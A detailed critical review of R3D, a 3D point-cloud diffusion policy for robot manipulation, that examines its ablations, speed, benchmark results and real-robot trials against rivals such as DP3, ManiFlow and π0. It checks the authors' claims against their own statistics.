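The average gain of 12.2 points is more than twice what chance in the trials could explain. Nearly all of it comes from the shoe and switch tasks, where the gains were 32 and 26 points. The microwave task had almost no room for improvement. On the card task, the dense version did 6 points worse, which could easily be due to chance.

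Hong and colleagues argue that dense features help most where fine spatial detail matters. The shoe and switch tasks fit this explanation, since the robot must set the shoe down with its toe pointing the right way, and the switch is a small target. Dense features didn't help with the playing card, though one might expect a thin card to require fine detail too.

The shoe result also seems to depend on pretraining. Without it, the dense version did no better than the pretrained encoder with global conditioning. On the switch task, pretraining made almost no difference, so dense conditioning was apparently enough on its own. Pooling everything into one vector may waste much of what the encoder learned from segmentation. Completing the comparison with a global policy trained from scratch would show how much the two improvements depend on each other.

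The diagram in the first version of the paper suggests that the global policy used DP3's decoder. That decoder consists of convolutions, which mix neighbouring time steps in the plan, whereas R3D's uses attention throughout. If the global policy did use DP3's decoder, some of the gain could come from the new type of network instead of the richer information about the scene.

### Earlier uses of the idea

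In the first version of the paper, Hong and colleagues described preserving the spatial layout of the features as "a key contribution". In the revised version, they dropped this claim, credited ManiFlow and FP3 with the same approach, and presented their own result as a check on it.

The idea predates both. *3D Diffuser Actor* (Ke, Gkanatsios and Fragkiadaki, 2025), first posted in 2024, introduced a transformer that denoises actions while attending to points in the scene. FP3 is a less clear precedent. It keeps a sequence of tokens that combine the point cloud, the robot's state and a written instruction, but Yang and colleagues describe passing this information to the denoiser through adaptive layer normalization, which, like FiLM, rescales and shifts features.

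Cross-attention doesn't require a transformer decoder. *Kinematics-Aware Diffusion Policy with Consistent 3D Observation and Action Space* (2025) chose it over FiLM but kept a convolutional decoder and a simple encoder like DP3's. According to *Attention-DP3* (2026), 3D diffusion policies still typically encode point clouds into compact vectors. R3D's ablation is evidence against doing so, at least for tasks like the shoe and the switch.

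### Predicting the gripper's pose as well

R3D's policy controls the robot by predicting joint angles. During training, it also predicts where the gripper will be, using three numbers for position and four for orientation. The extra data cost nothing, because the joint angles determine the gripper's pose through the arm's geometry, a calculation called forward kinematics. For a flat arm with two links of lengths l_1 and l_2 and joint angles θ_1 and θ_2, the gripper's position is

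x = l_1 · cos θ_1 + l_2 · cos(θ_1 + θ_2),  y = l_1 · sin θ_1 + l_2 · sin(θ_1 + θ_2).

If both links are 30 centimetres long and the arm is straight, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves the gripper about 1 centimetre, and the same error at the elbow moves it half as far. A loss on joint angles penalises both errors equally, while a loss on the gripper's position penalises the shoulder error more. The gripper's position usually determines whether a grasp succeeds, which is one reason to expect the extra task of predicting the gripper's pose to help. The pose is also in the same coordinates as the point cloud, so predicting it should help the network learn to relate the arm to the objects around it.

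The decoder denoises pose tokens alongside the joint-angle tokens. Pose tokens can attend to joint tokens, but a mask sets the attention scores in the other direction to minus infinity, so their weights are exp(−∞) = 0. An error in a predicted pose therefore can't feed into the joint angles that the robot executes.

Hong and colleagues say that the mask prevents the extra task from interfering with joint control. That is true when the policy runs, but less so in training. The total loss is the joint loss plus λ times the pose loss, where λ is a weight that the researchers choose. Because pose tokens read the joint tokens, the pose loss also adjusts the features in the joint tokens and the weights that produce them. The task could not help otherwise, but the same route allows it to do harm if λ is too large. The results for four values of λ, in per cent, were:

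| Weight λ | Place shoe | Move card | Beat hammer | Turn switch | Open microwave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 70 | 94 | 54 | 100 | 82.0 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 85 | 97 | 54 | 100 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 82 | 94 | 51 | 100 | 82.4 |
| 1 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 56 | 100 | 83.8 |

All three weights above zero gave a higher average than no pose task, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of weight. To their credit, they used a weight of 1 for the finished policy although 0.1 scored higher. But even the largest gain, 3 points, could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 4 points. All three comparisons also use the same baseline policy, so if it happened to turn out badly, every other policy would look better.

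The results on the card task suggest that this may have happened. That task accounts for the whole improvement. Without it, the four averages are 85.0%, 85.0%, 82.5% and 83.5%, so no weight does better than zero. The baseline's 70% on the card task is also oddly low, since a policy with neither augmentation nor the pose task scored 75% in the comparison of pretraining methods. The pose task may still help with moving cards, but it would take several training runs of the baseline to tell.

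### How deep should the decoder be?

Each decoder block contains one round of self-attention and one of cross-attention, and stacking more blocks gives the network more capacity. ManiFlow uses 12 blocks. When Hong and colleagues tried a 12-block decoder on a real robot, the policy often failed if an object's pose varied a lot, even though the training loss was low. They suspected overfitting, so they tested decoders of 2 to 12 blocks in simulation, with both R3D's transformer encoder and the light PointNet encoder that ManiFlow uses.

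Averaging their results for the card, shoe and switch tasks gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Encoder | 4 blocks | 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks | 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 47.7 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Transformer | 76.0 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 73.3 |

With only 2 decoder blocks, the transformer encoder averaged 67.7%, so a very shallow decoder seems to hurt it. It did best with 8 blocks and averaged 6 points less with 12. Hong and colleagues conclude that 12 blocks is past the optimum for both encoders, but the light encoder's averages rise slightly between 4 and 12.

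R3D also says that the light encoder peaks at 2 or 6 decoder blocks, which can be true of individual tasks. Its shoe score was highest with 6, and its card score apparently with 2. That would put its average with 2 blocks at about 52% or more, as high as with 12. The light encoder may therefore do best with 2 blocks, but its average would then dip at 4 and recover by 12, which is not a sign that deep decoders overfit. This pattern also doesn't support R3D's suggestion that a stronger encoder needs a deeper decoder than a light one.

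The evidence on the transformer encoder is better but still modest. According to the first version, Hong and colleagues averaged each score over five checkpoints. If they ran 100 trials per checkpoint, chance in the trials would explain a gap of only about 3 points between two averages. But the checkpoints come from one training run, and another run might differ by more. The averages also rise and fall as blocks are added, and 6 blocks do worse than both 4 and 8 for no obvious reason. The 8-block result is the best of six, so some of its lead is probably luck.

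With 50 demonstrations, making the decoder deeper than 4 blocks seems to bring little benefit. Hong and colleagues say on their project page that deeper decoders overfit, which is a less cautious reading of the results. The choice of encoder matters far more than decoder depth. The transformer encoder leads by 21 to 30 points at every depth in the table.

Hong and colleagues chose 4 blocks for the finished policy. It scores 3.3 points lower than the best result, which used 8 blocks, but plans faster.

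### Inference time

The decoder usually takes up most of the running time because it runs again at every denoising step. *ManiCM* (2024) had already found that this repetition slows policies that use point clouds. It trained the network to give consistent estimates of the clean action at neighbouring steps, so that the network can skip most steps. R3D instead uses a decoder that needs less computation.

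On one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, R3D's policy took 65 milliseconds to produce a plan. DP3 took 115, ManiFlow 122 and the image-based Diffusion Policy 140. The fifth policy, π0, which builds on a large vision-language model, took 138. Hong and colleagues also timed the decoders of DP3 and R3D separately, and subtraction gives the rest (all in milliseconds):

| Policy | Decoder | Everything else | Total |
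|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | 98.78 | 16.64 | 115.42 |
| R3D | 35.63 | 29.63 | 65.26 |

The decoder saves 63 milliseconds, but the rest of the policy, including the larger encoder, adds 13, for a net saving of 50 milliseconds.

Hong and colleagues say that their policy is the fastest despite having the highest-capacity encoder of the five. The claim about capacity can only refer to 3D encoders, because π0 uses PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters. Yet π0 takes about as long as the far smaller Diffusion Policy, so parameter count does not reliably predict speed.

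The timings weaken the case for 4 blocks. If the decoder's time grows in proportion to its depth, 8 blocks would take about 71 milliseconds and the whole policy about 101, which is still faster than the other four policies. A user who values success over speed could reasonably choose 8 blocks, though the 3.3-point gain may not be real. With 12 blocks, the total would be roughly 137 milliseconds, and the policy would lose its speed advantage.

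Inference time normally covers only the network's computation. Before that, the software merges the camera images into a point cloud, crops it and thins it out. On the real robot this happens about 30 times a second, so it could add up to 33 milliseconds if the steps run one after another. Hong and colleagues kept it that fast by switching off the network that cleans up the depth images in the training data. The arm also needs time to move, and it doesn't have to wait for a new plan before each movement because each plan covers several. Saving 50 milliseconds matters most when the scene changes unexpectedly and the robot has to replan.

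## How does R3D compare with other methods in simulation?

R3D had the highest average success rate in all four simulated comparisons that Hong and colleagues report. On RoboTwin 2.0, it clearly beat ManiFlow, its strongest rival, in the Easy setting, but its lead in the Hard setting is small enough to be due to chance. R3D's lead over ManiFlow seems to come mainly from data augmentation. Some much larger policies published later in 2026 do better on most of the same tasks.

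### RoboTwin 2.0: the Easy setting

Hong and colleagues chose five of RoboTwin's 50 tasks for each setting and used 50 demonstrations per task. The Easy success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Beat hammer | Move card | Turn switch | Open microwave | Place shoe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 91 | 85 | 56 | 100 | 87 | 83.8 |
| ManiFlow | 94 | 74 | 43 | 98 | 56 | 73.0 |
| DP3 | 72 | 68 | 46 | 61 | 58 | 61.0 |
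| Spatial Forcing | 47 | 60 | 37 | 85 | 22 | 50.2 |
| RDT | 77 | 43 | 35 | 37 | 35 | 45.4 |
| Diffusion Policy | 42 | 47 | 36 | 5 | 23 | 30.6 |
| Diffusion Policy with eVGGT | 17 | 4 | 29 | 69 | 9 | 25.6 |

The last four methods work from camera images. Spatial Forcing is a version of π0 with extra training on spatial structure, and eVGGT is an image encoder designed to capture 3D geometry. R3D's lead of 10.8 points over ManiFlow is about twice what chance variation in the trials could explain. More than half of that lead comes from the shoe task.

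The scores for DP3, RDT and Diffusion Policy are identical to the benchmark's official results, so Hong and colleagues presumably copied them. That is normal practice, but it means these policies trained under different conditions from R3D. For R3D, Hong and colleagues removed the moments in each demonstration when the robot's joints stood still, because policies that learn from such moments tend to freeze. The official DP3 policies probably learned from unfiltered recordings. They also trained for 3,000 epochs and planned 8 moments ahead, whereas R3D trained for 1,000 epochs and planned 16 moments ahead. Nobody has measured how much these differences matter, and the longer training could have helped DP3 or made it overfit.

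Adding the eVGGT encoder to Diffusion Policy appears to lower its average by 5 points. This result deserves less weight because the version with eVGGT trained for only 100 epochs, while the official version trained for 600.

The five tasks were chosen from 50, so the selection could favour R3D. In the official results, DP3 averages 61.0% on these five Easy tasks and 55.2% on all 50, while π0 averages 46.2% on the five and 46.4% on all 50. The five are therefore about as difficult as the full benchmark, although they could still suit R3D in particular.

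### RoboTwin 2.0: the Hard setting

Only the hammer task appears in both settings. The Hard success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Beat hammer | Adjust bottle | Lift pot | Place burger | Press stapler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 37 | 98 | 67 | 95 | 27 | 64.8 |
| ManiFlow | 31 | 96 | 65 | 72 | 44 | 61.6 |
| Diffusion Policy with eVGGT | 18 | 52 | 14 | 26 | 20 | 26.0 |
| DP3 | 8 | 62 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 22.6 |
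| RDT | 9 | 50 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 22.2 |
| ACT with eVGGT | 7 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 10.6 |

R3D leads ManiFlow by 3.2 points overall, but chance could explain a gap of about 5 points. On individual tasks, R3D was 23 points better at placing the burger and 17 points worse at pressing the stapler, and both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce.

The loss on the stapler has no obvious cause. Clutter leaves fewer points on a small object, but according to the first version of the paper, ManiFlow's Hard policy used 128 points and R3D's used 1,024.

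The averages understate the difficulty of the Hard setting. On the hammer task, R3D fell from 91% in Easy to 37% in Hard, and ManiFlow fell from 94% to 31%. The five tasks tested in the Hard setting are also easier than the full benchmark, at least for pretrained policies. In the official results, RDT averages 34.4% on these five tasks and 13.7% on all 50.

### What did the Hard policies train on?

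The official protocol, which Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* also describes, is to train policies only on clean demonstrations. Hong and colleagues say they followed the official setting of 50 demonstrations per task, but they don't say whether the demonstrations for the Hard tasks were clean.

The R3D comparison table suggests that at least some of the baseline scores were taken from earlier results. *ManiFlow* reports 64.7% on the pot task after training on 50 randomised demonstrations, and the table lists ManiFlow at 65%. DP3's scores match its official results, which came from training on clean demonstrations, on some tasks but not others. The hammer and burger scores are the same in both, at 8% and 18%. But DP3's score in the R3D table is 62% for adjusting the bottle, up from 3% in the official results, 10% for lifting the pot, up from 0%, and 15% for pressing the stapler, up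 from 3%.

The DP3 row may therefore combine policies trained on different kinds of data. If so, its average of 22.6% is hard to interpret, and part of R3D's 42-point lead over DP3 could come from training on randomised demonstrations. RDT's average of 22.2%, by contrast, is oddly low, 12 points below its official average on the same tasks. The comparison between R3D and ManiFlow is sounder if both were trained on randomised scenes, which seems likely but is unconfirmed.

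### Architecture or augmentation?

Three of the Hard tasks, the hammer, the pot and the burger, also appear in the augmentation ablation. This makes it possible to ask how R3D would compare with ManiFlow without its own random changes to the training data. The average success rates on these three tasks were:

| Policy | Augmentation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| R3D | All five changes | 66% |
| ManiFlow | Its own | 56% |
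| R3D | ManiFlow's set | about 50% |
| R3D | None | about 46% |

R3D's 10-point lead becomes a 6-point deficit when it uses ManiFlow's augmentation. The deficit is within the margin of about 7 points for three tasks, so it doesn't show that R3D's architecture is worse, but there is no sign that it is better either. The whole lead on these tasks depends on augmentation. Another comparison in the paper suggests that the ablation's starting score may have been low by chance, but using the higher score from that comparison would raise R3D's average without augmentation only to about 49%.

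The Easy results fit the same explanation. On the hammer, card and shoe tasks, R3D averaged about 76% without augmentation and 88% with it, while ManiFlow averaged 75% and DP3 66%. Without augmentation, R3D therefore led DP3 by about 10 points and ManiFlow by almost nothing. Its architecture may explain the lead over DP3, but the training differences already described could also contribute.

The encoder still matters. Inside R3D's own policy, the transformer encoder beat a light one of the kind ManiFlow uses by more than 20 points on Easy tasks. A large encoder may need strong augmentation before its advantages appear, or ManiFlow might gain just as much from the same augmentation and catch up. To find out, someone would have to train ManiFlow on coloured points with R3D's augmentation.

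### ManiSkill2

ManiSkill2 is a benchmark of simulated manipulation skills. Hong and colleagues used three of its tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations for each, or 20 times as many as on RoboTwin. The robot had to pick up a cube and bring it to a marked point, stack one cube on another, or insert a peg into a hole. Following *Point Cloud Matters*, they scored the peg task in three stages. The first version of the paper lists these success rates, in per cent:

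| Method | Pick cube | Stack cube | Grasp peg | Align peg | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 97 | 24 | 97 | 75 | 21 |
| ACT with PonderV2 | 87 | 35 | 65 | 23 | 2 |
| Diffusion Policy with PointNet | 70 | 0 | 83 | 16 | 1 |
| Diffusion Policy with SPUNet | 71 | 4 | 82 | 9 | 1 |
| DP3 | 57 | 14 | 41 | 3 | 0 |

SPUNet is a convolutional 3D encoder, and PonderV2 is a pretrained encoder with the same structure. Hong and colleagues report an average of 55.2% for R3D and 42.4% for the best rival, ACT with PonderV2. But R3D's five scores in this table average 62.8%. One of them would have to be 38 points lower for 55.2% to be correct, though R3D leads with either average.

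The average gives the peg task three times the weight of each of the other two. If only complete insertions count, R3D averages 47% over the three tasks and ACT with PonderV2 averages 41%, so R3D's lead shrinks to 6 points. R3D also scored 11 points lower than ACT with PonderV2 at stacking cubes.

The peg results are still impressive. Assuming that each stage requires the one before it, R3D aligned the peg about three quarters of the time after grasping it, whereas ACT with PonderV2 did so about a third of the time. Features from separate parts of the scene ought to help with precise alignment. But R3D inserted the peg only 28% of the time after aligning it.

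DP3 had a clear disadvantage in this comparison because R3D received colour and DP3 didn't. Hong and colleagues added a green sphere to the point cloud to mark the goal in the cube-picking task, and the two cubes in the stacking task are told apart by colour. DP3 could detect the shapes but not their colours, so its scores don't show how good its architecture is.

Training also differed. The two Diffusion Policy baselines trained for 1,800 epochs with batches of 32, while R3D trained for 1,000 epochs with batches of 2,048. On the same data, the baselines would have made more than 100 times as many updates to their weights, though each update used far fewer examples. It is hard to tell which method this favoured. The standard PointNet picked up the cube in 70% of trials, so it at least avoided the almost total failure it had inside DP3.

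### Meta-World

In the revised version, Hong and colleagues add a test on the Hard tasks of Meta-World, the source of the assembly and stick-pushing tasks in the DP3 paper. "Hard" here describes the tasks, not randomised scenes. A single policy had to learn all of them, whereas each policy in RoboTwin's official results learned only one task. R3D succeeded in 60.7% of trials and its closest rival in 51.7%.

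This result is useful evidence that R3D can handle several tasks at once. It isn't comparable with the 78.1% *ManiFlow* reports for its own policy on Meta-World, because that average covers 48 tasks at every level of difficulty.

### How R3D compares with the best policies of 2026

The highest RoboTwin 2.0 averages published in 2026 are around 95%. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 95.05% for its own system, which uses an AI agent to correct the robot's policy, and lists MotuBrain at 95.95%. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports 94.3% for a world action model, a policy that learns to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do.

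Vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text, also do well. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), a policy built on a two-billion-parameter model of this kind averages 89.8%. The older π0.5, a successor to π0, averages 79.8%.

These figures are averages over all 50 tasks and both settings, so they can't be compared with R3D's 83.8% or 64.8%. The training data differ too. *PerturBot* (2026) distinguishes two protocols now in use, one that trains on clean and randomised demonstrations and one that trains only on clean ones. Riemann-1.0 follows the first, with 50 clean and 500 randomised demonstrations per task, 11 times as many as R3D had.

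The choice of protocol can matter more than the choice of policy, so a Hard score is difficult to interpret without knowing how the policy was trained. After training on both clean and randomised scenes, π0.5 succeeds in 76.8% of trials in randomised scenes. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports 12.7% for a π0.5 baseline trained only on clean scenes. *World-Calibrated Proposal-to-Action Flow for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 43.8% for π0.5 in the Hard setting and 47.1% for its own policy.

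The closest comparison for R3D comes from *EffectWAM* (2026), which lists separate scores for each task after training on clean scenes only. Its policy has eight billion parameters. On the tasks that both papers report, the success rates, in per cent, are:

| Setting | Task | R3D | *EffectWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Beat hammer | 91 | 99 |
| Easy | Move card | 85 | 98 |
| Easy | Open microwave | 100 | 68 |
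| Easy | Place shoe | 87 | 96 |
| Hard | Beat hammer | 37 | 74 |
| Hard | Lift pot | 67 | 81 |
| Hard | Adjust bottle | 98 | 96 |
| Hard | Place burger | 95 | 98 |
| Hard | Press stapler | 27 | 80 |

R3D and EffectWAM have almost equal averages on the four Easy tasks (90.8% and 90.3%), because R3D's perfect score on the microwave task makes up for its lower scores elsewhere. That score is well above the 86% and 79% that *SWAM* (2026) and *ZimaBlue* (2026) report on the same task. Point clouds may help a policy open the microwave door, since ManiFlow scored 98%, but DP3, which also uses them, scored only 61%.

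On the five Hard tasks, EffectWAM averages 85.8%, 21 points more than R3D, although R3D was probably trained on randomised demonstrations and EffectWAM was not. The largest gap is on the stapler task, where *SWAM* also reaches 78%. R3D is therefore well behind the best policies in randomised scenes, at least on these tasks. Its network is hundreds of times smaller than theirs, but it gets perfect point clouds from the simulator, which camera-based policies do not.

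RoboTwin is becoming less useful for ranking the leading policies. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined 2,060 trials of LingBot-VA, a world action model that succeeded in 90.8% of them. Faults in the simulated contact between objects affected 52 of its 190 failures and 28 of its successes. A repeat of the test on 675 identical starting scenes produced a different outcome in 46 of them, or 7%. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 65% and 86%, but they matter when the leading systems differ by a percentage point or two.

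## Does R3D work on a real robot?

R3D works on a real robot in most of the six tasks Hong and colleagues tried. It succeeded in 60.7% of trials, against 44.0% for the image-based Diffusion Policy and 29.7% for DP3. These leads are too large to be due to chance. They are weaker evidence that 3D input helps in general, because Diffusion Policy beat DP3, a 3D policy, without using depth.

### The robot and its tasks

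The robot is an xArm6, an arm with six joints, and it uses two Intel RealSense D435 depth cameras. One camera is fixed in place facing the workspace, and the other is mounted on the wrist. For each task, a person steered the arm through 50 demonstrations. Each policy then had 50 trials per task, each lasting up to 60 seconds. A trial counted as a failure if the robot got stuck.

| Task | Starting position | Success |
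|---|---|---|
| Stack three blocks | Each block within 5 cm of its usual place, barely rotated | A stable tower of all three |
| Place cup | Anywhere in half of a 60 × 40 cm board, any rotation | Cup upright in one of two holes |
| Fit banana on plate | 10–15 cm from the plate, any rotation | Whole banana inside the plate, without touching the rim |
| Place kettle on stove | Within a 20 × 20 cm area, turned up to 60° either way | Lifted by its handle and centred on a blue target |
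| Open drawer | Within an L-shaped area | Pulled by its handle to at least half its full extension |
| Fold towel | Within a 70 × 50 cm area, turned up to 30° either way | Two sides aligned |

The criteria for the kettle and the towel give no tolerance in centimetres, so somebody has to judge close cases by eye.

### Turning two camera views into one point cloud

Each depth camera produces a point cloud in its own coordinates. The rotation and shift that carry the fixed camera's points into the robot's frame never change. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so the software has to work out its position again for every image. With each rotation and shift written as a single matrix, a point p moves as follows:

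p_base = T_hand(q) · T_camera · p_camera.

Here T_camera, which comes from calibration, describes how the camera is mounted on the hand, and T_hand(q) describes where the hand is when the joint angles are q. Once both clouds are in the robot's frame, merging them only requires joining two lists of points.

The wrist camera can record the side of a kettle handle that the fixed camera misses. But any surface that both cameras record appears twice, and the two copies line up only if the calibration is accurate. If the wrist camera's angle is wrong by 1 degree, its copy of a handle 50 centimetres away is off by about 9 millimetres, which could be enough to spoil a grasp.

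A wrist camera alone can be much harder to use. *ObstaDiff* (2026) describes an attempt to run DP3 with only a wrist camera in dense foliage. The point clouds were so unstable that the paper gives no success rate for DP3.

### Different point clouds in training and in use

Hong and colleagues process the point clouds differently in training and on the robot. For the training data, a neural network called the Camera Depth Model cleans up the depth images, and farthest point sampling then picks the 8,192 points that the policy receives. Both steps are slow. The simplest form of farthest point sampling needs about 2.5 billion distance calculations to pick 8,192 points from 300,000. On the robot, the software therefore uses the raw depth images and samples points uniformly.

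Uniform sampling and farthest point sampling give different point clouds even when the depth is perfect. A surface 20 centimetres from a camera gets 25 times as many points per square centimetre as one a metre away. Uniform sampling preserves this imbalance, while farthest point sampling largely removes it. So when the wrist camera approaches an object, the object takes up a larger share of the policy's input than it did in training. R3D's encoder also groups each patch centre with its nearest neighbours, so patches near the hand shrink.

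Raw depth may be a bigger problem than calibration errors. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies in Visual Imitation*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on clean simulated depth and then added errors during testing. Calibration errors of the size they expected on a real robot, about 1 centimetre and 1 degree, did little harm, but performance fell as the depth became noisier.

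The mismatch affects R3D, DP3 and ManiFlow, but not policies that use only camera images. It could therefore have made all three 3D policies look worse than they are. Hong and colleagues kept the Camera Depth Model off in every trial, so their results don't measure how much the mismatch lowers performance. Training on raw depth with uniform sampling would remove the mismatch.

### Results on all six tasks

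The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Policy | Stack blocks | Place cup | Fit banana | Place kettle | Open drawer | Fold towel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 12 | 82 | 64 | 76 | 64 | 66 | 60.7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 12 | 58 | 48 | 64 | 46 | 36 | 44.0 |
| DP3 | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 | 28 | 54 | 29.7 |

Hong and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the trial counts are enough to estimate them. For a success rate p in n trials, an approximate 95% interval is

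p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 14 points either way for 50 trials and 8 points for 150. When two policies are tested for 50 trials each, chance can explain a gap of up to about 20 points between them. That gap shrinks to about 11 points with 150 trials each and 8 points with 300.

R3D's average lead over Diffusion Policy is 16.7 points, well outside the margin of error with 300 trials behind each average. On individual tasks, only the leads on the cup (24 points) and the towel (30 points) exceed their margins of error. The leads on the banana, the kettle and the drawer, between 12 and 18 points, could each be due to chance, though it would be surprising if all three were. These margins don't account for variation between training runs.

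Every policy struggled to stack blocks. R3D and Diffusion Policy each built 6 towers in 50 attempts, and DP3 built one. If a tower took three equally difficult placements, a 12% success rate would mean that each placement worked about half the time. R3D placed the cup correctly in 82% of trials, so the number of steps doesn't fully explain the failures. Stacking a block probably takes more precision than placing the cup. R3D was also weak at stacking cubes in ManiSkill2.

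On the real robot, Diffusion Policy beat DP3 by 14.3 points, which is also more than chance would explain. In the Easy setting of RoboTwin 2.0, DP3 had scored twice as high as Diffusion Policy. Perfect point clouds probably helped DP3 in the simulator, and it lost that advantage on the robot.

Colour may also have contributed. The paper's main text says the policies received identical point clouds, but an appendix to the revised version says each kept its native input format, which for DP3 normally means points without colour. If so, DP3 could not have seen the blue target on the stove, though it could still have learned the stove's position if the stove stayed in place.

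### How R3D compares with π0 and ManiFlow

Hong and colleagues also tested ManiFlow and the pretrained model π0 on the kettle, drawer and towel tasks. This table gives the average success rates across them, in per cent, each from 150 trials. The intervals are for two cameras in normal light.

| Policy | Two cameras | 95% interval | One camera | Two cameras, coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 68.7 | 61–76 | 51.3 | 58.7 |
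| π0 | 52.0 | 44–60 | not tested | 44.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 48.7 | 41–57 | 30.7 | 36.7 |
| ManiFlow | 47.3 | 39–55 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| DP3 | 40.7 | 33–49 | 26.0 | 30.7 |

With two cameras, R3D's interval doesn't overlap any other method's, so chance in the trials is unlikely to explain its first place. The order of the other four is much less certain. π0, Diffusion Policy and ManiFlow are within 5 points of one another, and only the gap between π0 and DP3 reaches the 11-point margin.

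Most of R3D's lead over π0 and ManiFlow comes from the kettle task, where R3D succeeded in 76% of trials, π0 in 46% and ManiFlow in 36%. On the towel task, the three were nearly tied at 66%, 62% and 60%. The kettle has a thin handle, so this pattern fits the argument that separate features for each part of the scene help with fine detail. But the policies also differ in pretraining and other ways, and no trial on the real robot isolates the effect of any one component of R3D.

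The first version of the paper lists ViT-tiny as the R3D encoder behind these results, and the revised version lists the larger ViT-small, yet the scores on the three tasks are identical. A policy retrained with a different encoder would be very unlikely to get exactly the same scores, so one of the descriptions is presumably wrong. This matters for reproducing the results, because ViT-small did much better than ViT-tiny in simulation with 8,192 points.

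### One camera or two?

Every policy that Hong and colleagues tested with and without the wrist camera did better with it on every task. R3D gained 17.3 points, Diffusion Policy 18.0, DP3 14.7 and ManiFlow 9.3. Only ManiFlow's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The second camera again made the most difference on the kettle, adding 27.5 points averaged over the four policies, compared with 11 on the drawer and 6 on the towel. With one camera, Hong and colleagues saw larger errors in grasping the handle and centring the kettle, and the robot often froze partway through. A towel lying flat on a table hides little from a fixed camera, which may be why a second view added less on that task.

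Hong and colleagues argue that point clouds are naturally suited to combining several views, and that R3D makes better use of them. The first claim is geometrically reasonable, but these results don't show an advantage, because Diffusion Policy, which receives the two views as separate images, gained as much as R3D did. The trials do show that a close-up view helps, whether the policy receives it as an image or as part of a point cloud.

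Extra views can also help when they are used only in training. In *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026), DP3's success rate rose when it learned from demonstrations seen from the front and from nearby angles, even though it used only the front view when tested. A robot trained with a second camera might therefore keep some of the benefit when it runs with only one, though R3D's experiments don't test this.

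### Does R3D cope best with changing light?

To test robustness to colour, Hong and colleagues lit the scene with a disco lamp that kept changing colour. By their own figures, R3D's success rate fell by 10.0 points, as did DP3's. Diffusion Policy lost 12.0 points, π0 lost 8.0 and ManiFlow about 6.7. This contradicts their statement in the revised version that R3D's success rate dropped least.

The claim doesn't hold for relative losses either. R3D lost 14.6% of its original success rate and ManiFlow lost 14.1%. That difference and the others are too small to rank the policies by robustness. With 150 trials per condition, two policies' losses would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

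The lighting hurt all five policies on all three tasks. R3D still succeeded most often, at 58.7% compared with 44.0% for π0. For somebody choosing a policy for a room with unsteady lighting, the success rate under such lighting matters more than the size of the drop.

R3D's biggest loss, 18 points, came on the kettle task, where the robot has to find a blue target. Its colour jitter may not have prepared it for the red lamp, because changes in brightness, contrast and saturation leave a grey surface grey, whereas a red lamp turns it red. DP3's loss is harder to explain if DP3 ran without colour. The lamp may have disturbed the depth measurements, or the loss may be chance.

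### Does 3D input beat camera images on other robots?

Point clouds did better in the simulations in *Point Cloud Matters*, but results on real robots are more mixed and depend heavily on which policies researchers compare.

In *VO-DP* (2025), DP3 succeeded in 67.5% of trials on four real tasks and Diffusion Policy in 11.2%, the reverse of their order in R3D. But a newer policy that, like Diffusion Policy, used only images reached 87.9%. In *Adapt3R*, Wilcox, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each of six tasks a UR5 arm completed. An image policy averaged 72.2% and DP3 averaged 13.9%. Both papers attribute at least part of DP3's poor performance to noisy depth, and *R3DP* (2026) likewise reports that incomplete point clouds from consumer depth cameras often degrade DP3's performance.

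DP3 is a weak representative of 3D input, however, because it normally discards colour and compresses the scene into 64 numbers. *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, testing the large 3D policy FP3 against the image-based π0.5. Over four tasks with 20 trials each, FP3 averaged 43.8% and π0.5 37.5%, a difference well within the margin of error of about 15 points. FP3 did better at putting a peg in a hole (55% against 20%) and worse at picking and placing objects (25% against 50%), where it often chose the wrong object. This suggests that depth helps a robot position its hand, while pretraining on images and text helps it recognise what to pick up.

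Lee and colleagues then gave π0.5 both kinds of information. For every pixel of the camera image, they added the 3D position of the surface relative to the gripper. The average rose to 70.0%, far above either policy's. Wilcox and colleagues similarly attached features from a pretrained image network to 3D points, and their policy completed 85.0% of its tasks on average.

These hybrids are the most important methods missing from R3D's real-robot comparison. R3D also combines colour and position, but its encoder was trained on 3D scans, and on far fewer examples than the hybrids' networks.

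R3D's trials don't include a moved camera, a change that 3D input ought to handle well. When Wilcox and colleagues switched to a camera position that the policies had not seen, the image policy fell from 72.2% to 27.8%. 3D Diffuser Actor fell further, from 91.1% to 35.6%, although it works with 3D points. Their own policy barely changed, at 79.4%. They suspect that the others depended too much on how the points were distributed, which changes with the viewpoint. Putting points in the robot's frame is therefore not enough to make a policy robust to changes in camera position.

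An image policy can also cope better with new viewpoints if it knows where the camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, describe the line of sight through each pixel with six numbers,

(d, c × d),

where d is the direction of the line and c is the position of the camera. They supply these numbers along with the image. Without them, a policy has to infer the camera's position from the picture, and Jiang and colleagues found that it often does so from the background, which fails when the background changes.

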